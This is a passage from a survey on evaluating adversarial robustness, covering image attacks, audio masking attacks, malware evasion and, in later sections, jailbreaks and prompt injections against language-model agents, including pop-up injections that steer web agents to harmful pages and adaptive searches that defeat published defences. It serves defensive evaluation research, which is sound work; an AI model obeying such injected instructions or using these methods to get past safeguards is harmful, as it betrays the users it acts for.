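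- Transfer attacks use adversarial examples made for a similar network, often the same one without the defence.
- A random search tries a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images.

The evaluator should compare the results image by image, and look closely at any image that only the weaker attack could beat.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example. On k-Winners-Take-All, the defence designed to mask gradients, the paper's best gradient attack left 32.34% accuracy, while a random search that used only the network's scores left 20.44%. The check can also give a false alarm. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, the same random search left 88.56% accuracy and the gradient attacks left 90.57%, although most of that network's robustness within its budget is real. The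 check can also miss a problem when both kinds of attack fail, which often happens with randomised defences.

If doubling the number of steps raises an attack's success rate, the attack hadn't finished. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually settle within 100 or 1,000 steps, but in one case researchers needed a million. Black-box attacks can take more than 100,000 queries. They also recommend checking random starting points, which can shorten the measured distance by 10%. An attack stuck at a zero gradient will still pass the doubling check, because extra steps change nothing.

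**An evaluation that uses several attacks must count an input as fooled if any of them succeeds.** Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang. Accuracy was 31.19% under the strongest single attack and 29.35% when they combined all four in this way.

If a defence makes random choices, the evaluator should first hold those choices constant and confirm that the attack then works. It also helps to run both targeted and untargeted attacks. Untargeted attacks should be easier, but many lower the score of the right label, and raising the score of one particular wrong label sometimes works when that fails.

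Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could pass all of them, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues', fail some of them. They tell readers not to follow the list blindly. Croce and Hein later found that even papers that tried to follow the guide could get the evaluation wrong.

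### Planting adversarial examples

The guide also suggests trying a new attack on a network deliberately made vulnerable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test that keeps most of the original defence in place.

The evaluator starts with one test image and a budget of 8/255, and generates two groups of random variations of the image, one well inside the budget (for example, within 4/255) and the other exactly at 8/255. The evaluator replaces the defended network's last layer with one that has only two labels, "inner" and "edge", and trains only this new layer until it separates the two groups perfectly. The original image belongs to the inner group, so every edge image is now an adversarial example within the budget.

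The evaluator runs the original attack on this modified network, then repeats the whole procedure for other images. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the original network's, because some weak attacks fail only when the outputs are very large or very small.

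A high score means little if random changes can easily find the planted examples. The evaluator therefore also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries to the network, and the attack has to do much better than these. The evaluator can make the test harder by training on more inner images or by moving the boundary between the labels closer to the edge images. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach that success rate on any version, it has failed the test.

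Zimmermann and colleagues checked that the test separated weak attacks from strong ones, using a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. On the real defence, the designers' own attack reduced accuracy to 32.32%, a better attack reduced it to 8.16%, and the best reduced it to 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the best one still found a planted example every time.

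Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task. In the inverted version, the attack must find planted examples that the detector rejects, which is hard if it ignores the detector.

#### What the test found

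Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks on eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, but not the other two.

One of these defences was by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack on it scored 0.04 because a mistake in the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack on it ignored the detector, and so scored only 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

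Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack tried to move each image away from the network's predicted label, not from the correct one, so when the network was already wrong, the attack could correct it. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random changes found planted examples more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make it harder.

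The test caught eleven of the thirteen defPence evaluations, all of which turned out to be flawed. This result doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag a sound evaluation. For four defences, even the attack that broke them failed the test. Their low scores may mean that a still stronger attack exists, as the people who broke one of the defences had suggested.

The score also only approximates the s in the formula at the start of this section, because a planted example lies in a random direction at the edge of the budget, and real ones may be easier or harder to find. But if an attack misses 96% of planted examples, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that none exist.

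### Six signs of a failing attack

A low test score shows that an attack is weak, but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause by monitoring the attack as it runs. They define six warning signs:

- **No usable gradient.** The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error.
- **Unstable loss.** The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points extremely close to the image.
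- **Silent success.** The attack finds an adversarial example along the way but returns a later image that isn't adversarial.
- **Unfinished search.** The best loss is still improving noticeably when the attack stops.
- **Transfer failure.** The result fools the simplified network the attacker used for the search, but not the real defence.
- **Unlimited failure.** The attack fails even without a budget.

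The check for an unfinished search divides the improvement in the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run, and raises a warning if the result is at least 1%. Suppose the best loss starts at 5.0, falls to 1.2 after 90 steps, and reaches 1.0 after 100. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total improvement of 4.0, or 5%, so the attack should have continued.

Pintor and colleagues discovered silent success, a fault in the versions of projected gradient descent in the four most-used attack libraries. The fix is to keep the best image from the whole run instead of the last.

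They then repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, and repaired the attacks according to the warnings.

| Defence | Warnings | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | no gradient, unlimited failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search, unlimited failure | 67% | 9% |
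| Random input transformations | unstable loss, silent success, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | unfinished search, unlimited failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | unfinished search, unlimited failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | no gradient, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | unfinished search, unlimited failure | 75% | 3% |

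Some repairs were trivial. For Ensemble Diversity, which combines several networks, Pintor and colleagues only had to increase the number of attack steps from 10 to 100. Deep Neural Rejection required more thought because it has an extra label for suspicious images, and the attack sometimes got stuck on that label until they modified the attack to avoid it.

No warning appeared when they attacked an undefended network, whose accuracy under attack was 0%, or an adversarially trained one, whose accuracy was 48%. That is some evidence against constant false alarms, but only from two networks. They also examined six more recent defences and found that attacks with no distance limit failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable. But they didn't show that a repaired attack lowered the accuracy of any of the six, so the warnings may reflect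 how the attack behaves at huge distances more than how strong it is at 8/255.

### AutoAttack

An evaluator could avoid many of these faults by using an attack that adjusts itself. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, for this purpose. It counts a model as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds.

The first is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps twice the size of the budget and checks its progress at fixed points (in a 100-step run, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99). At each check, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. This lets it explore the whole permitted region with large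 steps before refining the best result with smaller ones.

The second attack uses the same search with a different loss. As with defensive distillation, very large scores can make the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss vanish. Croce and Hein instead use a ratio of differences between scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the right label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right label is panda, and the network scores panda 9, gibbon 4, dog 1 and all other labels lower, the loss is −5/8. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The attack raises the loss, which reaches zero when gibbon's score equals panda's. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn.

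The choice of loss can make a large difference. On a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under the attack with the new loss.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that fools the model, instead of the most damaging change within a size limit. The fourth is the Square Attack, the random search that did well against k-Winners-Take-All. It uses 5,000 queries to the model instead of gradients, so it can succeed when gradient masking stops the other three.

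Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, where the result was within 0.03 percentage points of that from an attack with 180 restarts. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. They also tested nine randomised models, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and found lower accuracy than reported for all nine.

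The results also show why AutoAttack needs several attacks. On at least one network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for the Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and almost 12 for the attack with the new loss, which was the most reliable.

#### Where AutoAttack fails

AutoAttack adjusts its step size but not its objective. As a result, the dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues studied was about twice as accurate under AutoAttack as under their corrected attack, and running AutoAttack for more steps wouldn't have removed the difference.

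AutoAttack also needs gradients for three of its four parts. Pintor and colleagues couldn't run its two gradient-descent attacks directly on the JPEG defence, so they ran them on the network without the compression and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the defended network. These attacks left accuracy at 51% and 70%, compared with 1% for their repaired attack. On k-Winners-Take-All, where the loss is full of jumps, the same two attacks left accuracy at 35% and 28%, compared with 9% for an attack that averaged over nearby points. These figures cover only two components of AutoAttack, the second in its untargeted form, so the full set might have reduced accuracy further.

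The new loss works poorly against Deep Neural Rejection, which gives nearly equal scores to all labels for unfamiliar images. The loss divides by a difference between scores, so it stops being useful when that difference is close to zero. An attack using it left the defence with 20% accuracy, while the cross-entropy attack left 2%. Rounding errors in the gradient can also be a problem. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier loss, MIFPE, that reduces them by dividing the scores by the gap between the top two. In 100 steps, MIFPE came close to what AutoAttack achieves in 4,900.

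RobustBench now flags a result as potentially flawed if accuracy is lower under the Square Attack than under the gradient attacks, which automates one item from the 2019 checklist. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. A defence with an unusual output or a component that blocks gradients needs further testing even if it scores well against AutoAttack.

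### Attacks that look for the smallest distance

A distance comparison needs attacks that search for the nearest adversarial example. The Carlini-Wagner attack does this, but its repeated search for the constant c makes it slow. DDN, short for "decoupled direction and norm", avoids that search. After each step, it reduces the current distance slightly if the image already fools the network and increases it if not. It uses the gradient only to set the direction of the step. FMN, or "fast minimum-norm", applies a similar idea to all the common distance measures.

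Papers that introduce such attacks usually report that the new attack beats earlier ones, but these comparisons often use different networks and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks under the same conditions. Many of them exist in several software libraries, so it tested 102 implementations. It used five networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. It also included attacks that work within a budget, adding a search for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

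Nobody knows the true minimum distances for these networks, so Cinà and colleagues used the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found for each image. They scored each attack by the area under its accuracy curve:

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

Here ρ is clean accuracy, A is the area for the attack, A* is the area for the best distances, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best distances bring accuracy to zero. An attack that always matches the best distance scores 1.

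Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the best distances are 0.2 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.4 and A* is 0.3. An attack that finds distances of 0.3 and 0.4 has an area of 0.35, so it scores (0.4 − 0.35)/(0.4 − 0.3), or 50%, even though its average distance is only 17% too large. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean that an attack's distances are 7% too large.

For L2 distance on CIFAR-10, DDN and AutoAttack's self-adjusting gradient descent both scored 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. DDN took about 278 seconds and the gradient descent about 709. For L∞ distance, AutoAttack's two gradient attacks scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. The gaps were much larger for L0, where σ-zero scored 98.4% and FMN, in second place, scored 85.3%. No attack scored 100% for any distance, so an evaluator who wants the smallest distances should run several.

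The Carlini-Wagner attack isn't among the top five for L2 in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, but they had to fit its whole search, which normally takes many thousands of steps, into 2,000 passes. It may still find small distances if the evaluator has time for a longer search.

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. AutoAttack's gradient descent scored 90.9% for L1 distance on CIFAR-10 in the original code and about 26% in a library called ART. By default, ART restarted the attack five times, which used up the allowance before the attack had tried smaller budgets. On ImageNet with L2 distance, the original code scored 36.2% using cross-entropy, and another library's version scored 95.9% using the ratio loss. Readers can't judge the distances if a paper names the attack but not the library, loss and settings.

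Even the reference distances in AttackBench are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If every attack misses that example for an image, the attack with the smallest distance still counts as perfect on that image.

### Bounds from above and below

Unlike an attack, a proof can establish a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Researchers call this distance a certified lower bound. If a proof rules out adversarial examples within 0.6 of an image and an attack finds one at 1.2, the minimum adversarial distance must lie between 0.6 and 1.2. Better attacks and proofs may narrow this range.

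For a distance comparison, the evaluator needs bounds for both networks. Suppose they are as follows for the same image:

| Network | Certified lower bound | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Defended | 0.6 | 1.2 |

An evaluator who looks only at the attacks will report that the defence triples the distance. The true increase could be as small as 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 times, and as large as 1.2/0.3, or four times:

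$$\frac{L_{\text{def}}}{U_{\text{undef}}}\;\le\;\frac{d_{\text{def}}}{d_{\text{undef}}}\;\le\;\frac{U_{\text{def}}}{L_{\text{undef}}}$$

L and U are the lower and upper bounds. The left-hand side requires a proof only for the defended network and an attack only on the undefended one. This helps because proofs for ordinary networks are often infeasible, and an evaluator can still guarantee an increase of at least 1.5 times. A weak attack on the undefended network lowers this guaranteed figure, so it can't exaggerate the benefit. The same reasoning applies to averages over many images.

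A proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier that Zhang and colleagues (2020) had trained to be easy to certify. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, a proof guarantees robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%. The true figure is between the two, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.38% under their own attack, which would have left 306 undecided.

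Few networks have bounds this close. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but they noted in 2019 that most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best unproven defences often appeared far more robust than proven ones. In 2020, Croce and Hein made the same comparison for large changes to CIFAR-10 images. A proof also covers only the images it was run on, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new images that users submit.

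### Can a program design an adaptive attack?

Without a proof, an evaluation depends on how well the attacker has adapted to the defence, and that takes skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020, based on thirteen defences they broke, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original evaluation might have failed, wrote a loss to test the guess, and revised it when the attack didn't work.

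A program can do parts of this process. It can detect a zero gradient and replace the component responsible, average over randomness, or add steps until the loss converges. Pintor and colleagues built such a procedure and call it semi-automated. They couldn't automate the repairs that needed a new loss, either because the attack left out part of the defence or because it was stuck where no adversarial example could be found.

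Other researchers have automated the choice among existing attacks. Adaptive AutoAttack tries many combinations of settings and losses, and according to Pintor and colleagues it beats AutoAttack by some margin but takes much more computation. Composite Adversarial Attacks searches for good sequences of attacks. Yu and colleagues object that most automated tools share the same definition of success, so a defence that exploits that definition can appear robust under all that share it. Yu and colleagues had to work out the correct definition for dummy classes themselves.

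These examples support Tramèr and colleagues if automation means running a fixed program or searching a fixed set of options. But an AI agent that can read a defence's code and write its own attack could in principle do the tailoring that they did by hand. Carlini, Tramèr and others tested this in 2025 with AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which agents try to break published defences. Their agent broke about three quarters of a set of simplified, homework-style defences, but only about one in eight of the real research implementations.

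Some adaptive attacks can therefore be automated, contrary to the strongest reading of the 2020 claim, but at that point most attacks on real research code still needed a person. The gap also suggests that applying the standard tricks to someone else's research code is harder than knowing them. Coding agents have improved quickly since then, so the rates are probably out of date.

When an agent breaks a defence, anyone can check the result by running the adversarial images through the network and measuring their distances. The evaluator must still estimate s if the agent fails. If an agent breaks only one real defence in eight, its failures are little evidence that the other seven are robust. Planting adversarial examples tests an agent's attack as well as it tests a person's.

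## Evaluating defences for audio, malware and language models

Both tests also apply to sound recordings because a recording, like an image, is a long list of numbers. An attacker who wants a speech recogniser to transcribe a different sentence changes those numbers slightly, and people can listen for the change.

### Decibels and masking

Audio researchers usually give the size of a change in decibels, relative to the recording. If P_x is the average power of the recording and P_δ that of the added sound, the signal-to-noise ratio is

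$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so a change with a hundredth of the recording's amplitude has a ten-thousandth of its power, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 40 decibels. The distance comparison works as before, except that a ratio of distances becomes a difference in decibels. A defence that triples the L2 distance an attacker needs lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 9.5 decibels.

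This figure ignores masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones close to it in frequency. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built an attack around it. They cut the recording into short overlapping windows and calculated, for each frequency k, the level θ(k) below which a listener won't hear an added sound. The attack then tries to reduce

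$$\ell_\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta(k),\,0\}$$

where p_δ(k) is the level of the added sound and n the number of frequencies. Suppose a loud vowel hides anything below 45 decibels at nearby frequencies, while in a quiet band the threshold is 5. An added sound of 40 decibels next to the vowel contributes nothing to the formula, and nobody hears it. A sound of 20 decibels in the quiet band is 15 above the threshold and audible, although it has only a hundredth of the power.

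Qin and colleagues start from a small change that fools the recogniser, then drop the L∞ limit and push the added sound below the level at which a listener could hear it over the original audio. Any extra power in the added sound would give the attack a worse signal-to-noise score, even if it made the attack harder to hear.

The attack produced the chosen sentence on all 1,000 audiobook clips. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which limited the largest change to the waveform, also succeeded on all 100 clips used for comparison. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, dropped three who failed check questions, and gave each person 20 tasks from one of three listening tests.

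| Question | Unaltered clips | Older attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain noise? ("yes") | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of two clips is more natural? (chose the original) | 50% if guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? ("yes") | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Listeners who heard one clip at a time called the masked clips noisy about as often as clean ones. The four-point difference wasn't statistically significant, though that doesn't prove there is none. When people could compare a clip with the original, they scored 66%, which is what they would get by noticing something in about a third of the pairs and guessing at the rest. The third test suggests that they noticed a difference in only about 11% of pairs, after allowing for false alarms, so the result depends a good deal on what listeners are asked.

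Qin and colleagues also made versions meant to work despite simulated room echo, but these produced the chosen sentence only about half the time. Listeners heard noise in 83% of these versions and in 6% of the clean clips, compared with 19% of the clean clips in the first study. The researchers think hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. An evaluator therefore can't reuse the false-alarm rate from another study.

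Other groups have tested whether the words still sound the same. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners wrote down what they heard and recognised only the original words. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) reports that allowing for masking improved the signal-to-noise ratio and listeners' judgements but raised the word error rate. All these experiments test attacks. To test a defence, an evaluator would run the masked attack with and without the defence, then compare how far the added sound rises above the threshold and what listeners notice.

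### Programs that must still run

Carlini and colleagues note that the harm and the way an attacker causes it depend on the domain. In malware detection, for example, an attacker might have a password-stealing program that a classifier recognises as malware. The attacker needs a version that the classifier accepts and that still steals passwords, whether or not it looks like the original.

For programs, distance is a poor guide to which changes are possible. An attacker can easily add a megabyte of data that a program never uses, and the program may work as before. But changing a single byte in the wrong place can crash the program, leaving the change useless to the attacker.

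The evaluator has to check behaviour instead. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always do the same thing, so in practice the evaluator runs both versions on an isolated machine and compares what they do. This comparison can miss differences that appear only under other conditions.

Many classifiers also work from a list of features, such as the functions a program calls, rather than the program itself. An attack that searches over such lists may find one that fools the classifier but matches no working program. Unlike an altered image, an altered feature list that fools the classifier is little proof of a successful attack until somebody has built the program and run it.

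It still makes sense to compare a defended classifier with an undefended one, provided attackers put the same effort into evading both. The evaluator can compare the share of working malicious programs that get past each classifier and the share of harmless programs that each one rejects.

### Prompts without an original

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads while it works for the user, such as an email or a web page. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending mail or moving money.

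There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by a few characters but have opposite meanings, while "Please settle the bill" means the same as the first but shares almost no wording with it. A neural network could score similarity of meaning, but an attacker could look for text that it scores wrongly, as with LPIPS.

Attacks on language models often have no original input to stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that image researchers needed a distance limit because the right answer depends on the input. A forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the prompt, so an attacker can write a jailbreak from scratch. Someone still has to decide which prompts count as attacks, because asking a model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful text without revealing any new weakness.

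The only part of the perceptual similarity test that still applies is whether the text would make a reader suspicious, and that matters only if a person is likely to read it.

### Success rates, queries and cost

Evaluators mostly report the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker gets what they want. It needs a budget, just as robust accuracy does, because attackers can try again. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's figures for injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% success after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate after k attempts would be

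$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The measured rate after a hundred attempts is much lower, at 63%, probably because some cases are far harder than others. Reporting only the 4.7% would make the model look very safe, while reporting only the 63% would leave out how much work the attacker had to do.

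The number of queries is the closest equivalent to a distance, and a plot of success against queries resembles the robust accuracy curve. But unlike the minimum adversarial distance, which is a property of the model, the number of queries depends on the search, so a lucky attacker could find a successful prompt on the first try if one exists. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that attempts by people and by programs aren't comparable, since a program may make many more attempts and still finish sooner.

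Measuring the money or computing time an attack takes avoids that problem but raises the question of how much is enough. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. But a day of computing could be enough protection for a company whose attackers stand to gain only a few dollars. The measurement is useful to such a company as long as nobody presents it as proof that the defence can't be broken.

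Evaluators measure usefulness instead of clean accuracy. They count how many ordinary tasks the defended model completes and how often a detector stops harmless ones.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attack succeeded. A program can check whether an agent sent an email, but for jailbreaks another language model usually judges whether the answer was harmful. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing harmful. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can also score almost perfectly, because it blocks what the judge would have flagged. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

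### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a separate detector, and some rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% under adaptive attacks. A detector called PIGuard did better, with adaptive attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

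More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every scenario. An automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the contest. Comparing many people with a single run of the program favours the people, but the best individual who tried all 29 also did slightly better than the search, at 75%.

Because the original papers used different tasks, Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking all twelve. Part of their study does allow a comparison with an undefended baseline. They ran the same search on several versions of an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which some of the material contains injected instructions. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model:

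| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

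An evaluator who ran only the fixed attack would conclude that MELON and PIGuard stop every injection. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard had a real but partial benefit, and the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting, which marks parts of the text to help the model tell trusted material from the rest, made almost no difference.

The baseline matters even more with GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack failed every time without any defence, so a 0% success rate with a defence added would not be evidence that the defence worked. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model and 47% with Spotlighting. This doesn't fit Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that defences of this kind give no improvement over the undefended model. But they ran only one search per scenario and say that searches vary a lot, so the 28-point gap may be partly chance.

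The reported median query counts leave out cases where the search failed, a problem that also affects average distances. For GPT-5 Mini, the median is 73.5 queries with Spotlighting and 58 without a defence. But in more than half of the Spotlighting cases, the search stopped unsuccessfully after 800 queries. Counting those cases as more than 800 queries would put the median above 800.

### Rules outside the model

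Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This certainty resembles a robustness proof for an image network, but it also limits the agent, which can't plan ahead if its task depends on what an email says.

Some related defences use fixed rules outside the model to decide which actions the agent may take. Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers have tested these defences mostly on fixed attacks, and propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules and adapts to them. The evaluator reports attack success, usefulness compared with an undefended agent, how often the agent asks the user for approval, and the extra computation required.

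A small test of Progent, which checks each action an agent takes against rules that a language model writes and updates, used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent and tasks from three parts of AgentDojo. Over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Under the standard attack, the defence also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many calls to language models.

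An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so such an attacker can do better than 2.6%. Choosing the more successful of the two attacks for each part of the benchmark gives 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to get past the rules also made the agent less likely to obey. They call the result one small data point and say it may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They work for a company that sells security tools of this kind, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed.

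The sixfold reduction under the standard attack is better supported, at least for this agent. It comes from two parts of the benchmark, because the agent ignored every injection in the third even without a defence.

### Pop-ups that look ordinary

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use websites on a person's behalf. The attacker shows a pop-up with an ordinary-looking request and a button that links to a harmful page. The benchmark has 360 pages with such pop-ups, half for agents that see only a screenshot and half for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and links. It records separately whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, interacts with it and completes the harmful action.

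Without a defence, the fixed pages led to the harmful action in 92.0% of runs for screenshot agents and 89.3% for the others. Most defences barely changed these rates. The best, a detector called SnapGuard, reduced them to 24.3% and 15.9%, but they rose to 78.3% and 80.6% when the attacker could use feedback from the defence to revise each page over up to ten rounds. Under this adaptive attack, the average rates over all defences were 91.87% and 91.99%.

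Zhang and colleagues ran the undefended agents only on the fixed pages, so it is uncertain how much SnapGuard still helps against the adaptive attack. Three detectors that raised no alarm on the fixed pages can serve as a rough substitute for the undefended agents. With these detectors in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in about 94% to 97% of runs, which suggests that SnapGuard still prevents the harmful action in about 15 to 19 of every 100 runs. A longer search might lower that number.

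DeAction, which checks whether an action fits the user's task, kept the rate at 74.1% for agents with page information. It also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. The researchers then trained another detector, WARD, on their own attack pages. It stopped every fixed attack but flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 38.9% for the other. The fixed attacks used the kind of pages WARD had trained on, so stopping them is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who adapts to the new version.

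Attackers may not need to query the target. Pages that worked on one agent succeeded, on average, in 84% to 95% of runs on two other models behind the same defences. Query limits would do little to stop an attacker who can prepare the pages on a copy of the defence.

Requiring a pop-up to look ordinary is partly a test of perceptual similarity, but there is no original to compare it with. A keyword check kept each pop-up to its theme, but that doesn't show whether people would trust it.

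### Are these problems harder than image robustness?

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for images, where the problem remains unsolved after a decade. Besides the lack of a distance measure and the unreliable judges, they point out that attacks are harder to search for. An image attack can follow a gradient because pixels can change by small amounts, but words can't, and human experts often find better attacks than programs do. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier. Companies also update their models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a result.

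They discuss several replies to their own argument, including that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one. They accept that attacks on real systems are worth publishing when the harm is clear, but want scientific work to use narrower problems where progress is measurable. For example, researchers could limit a jailbreak to a prefix of fixed length, which would restore a budget for the attacker.

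Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because the model only has to avoid certain answers, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Some people think that layers of safeguards will make failures rare enough, but Rando and colleagues respond that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

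Some researchers also note that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the best ones. The AgentDojo results fit both statements. Undefended GPT-5 Mini withstood every fixed attack and took more queries to beat than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the adaptive search still succeeded in three quarters of cases. These results aren't independent support for Rando and colleagues' view, since Carlini and Tramèr worked on both papers.

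The argument applies more fully to jailbreaks than to injections against agents. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection often has a clear goal whose success a program can measure directly. With an open model and a published set of tasks, another team can repeat the whole comparison, including the undefended baseline, but can't tell from the results how close the attack came to the best possible one.
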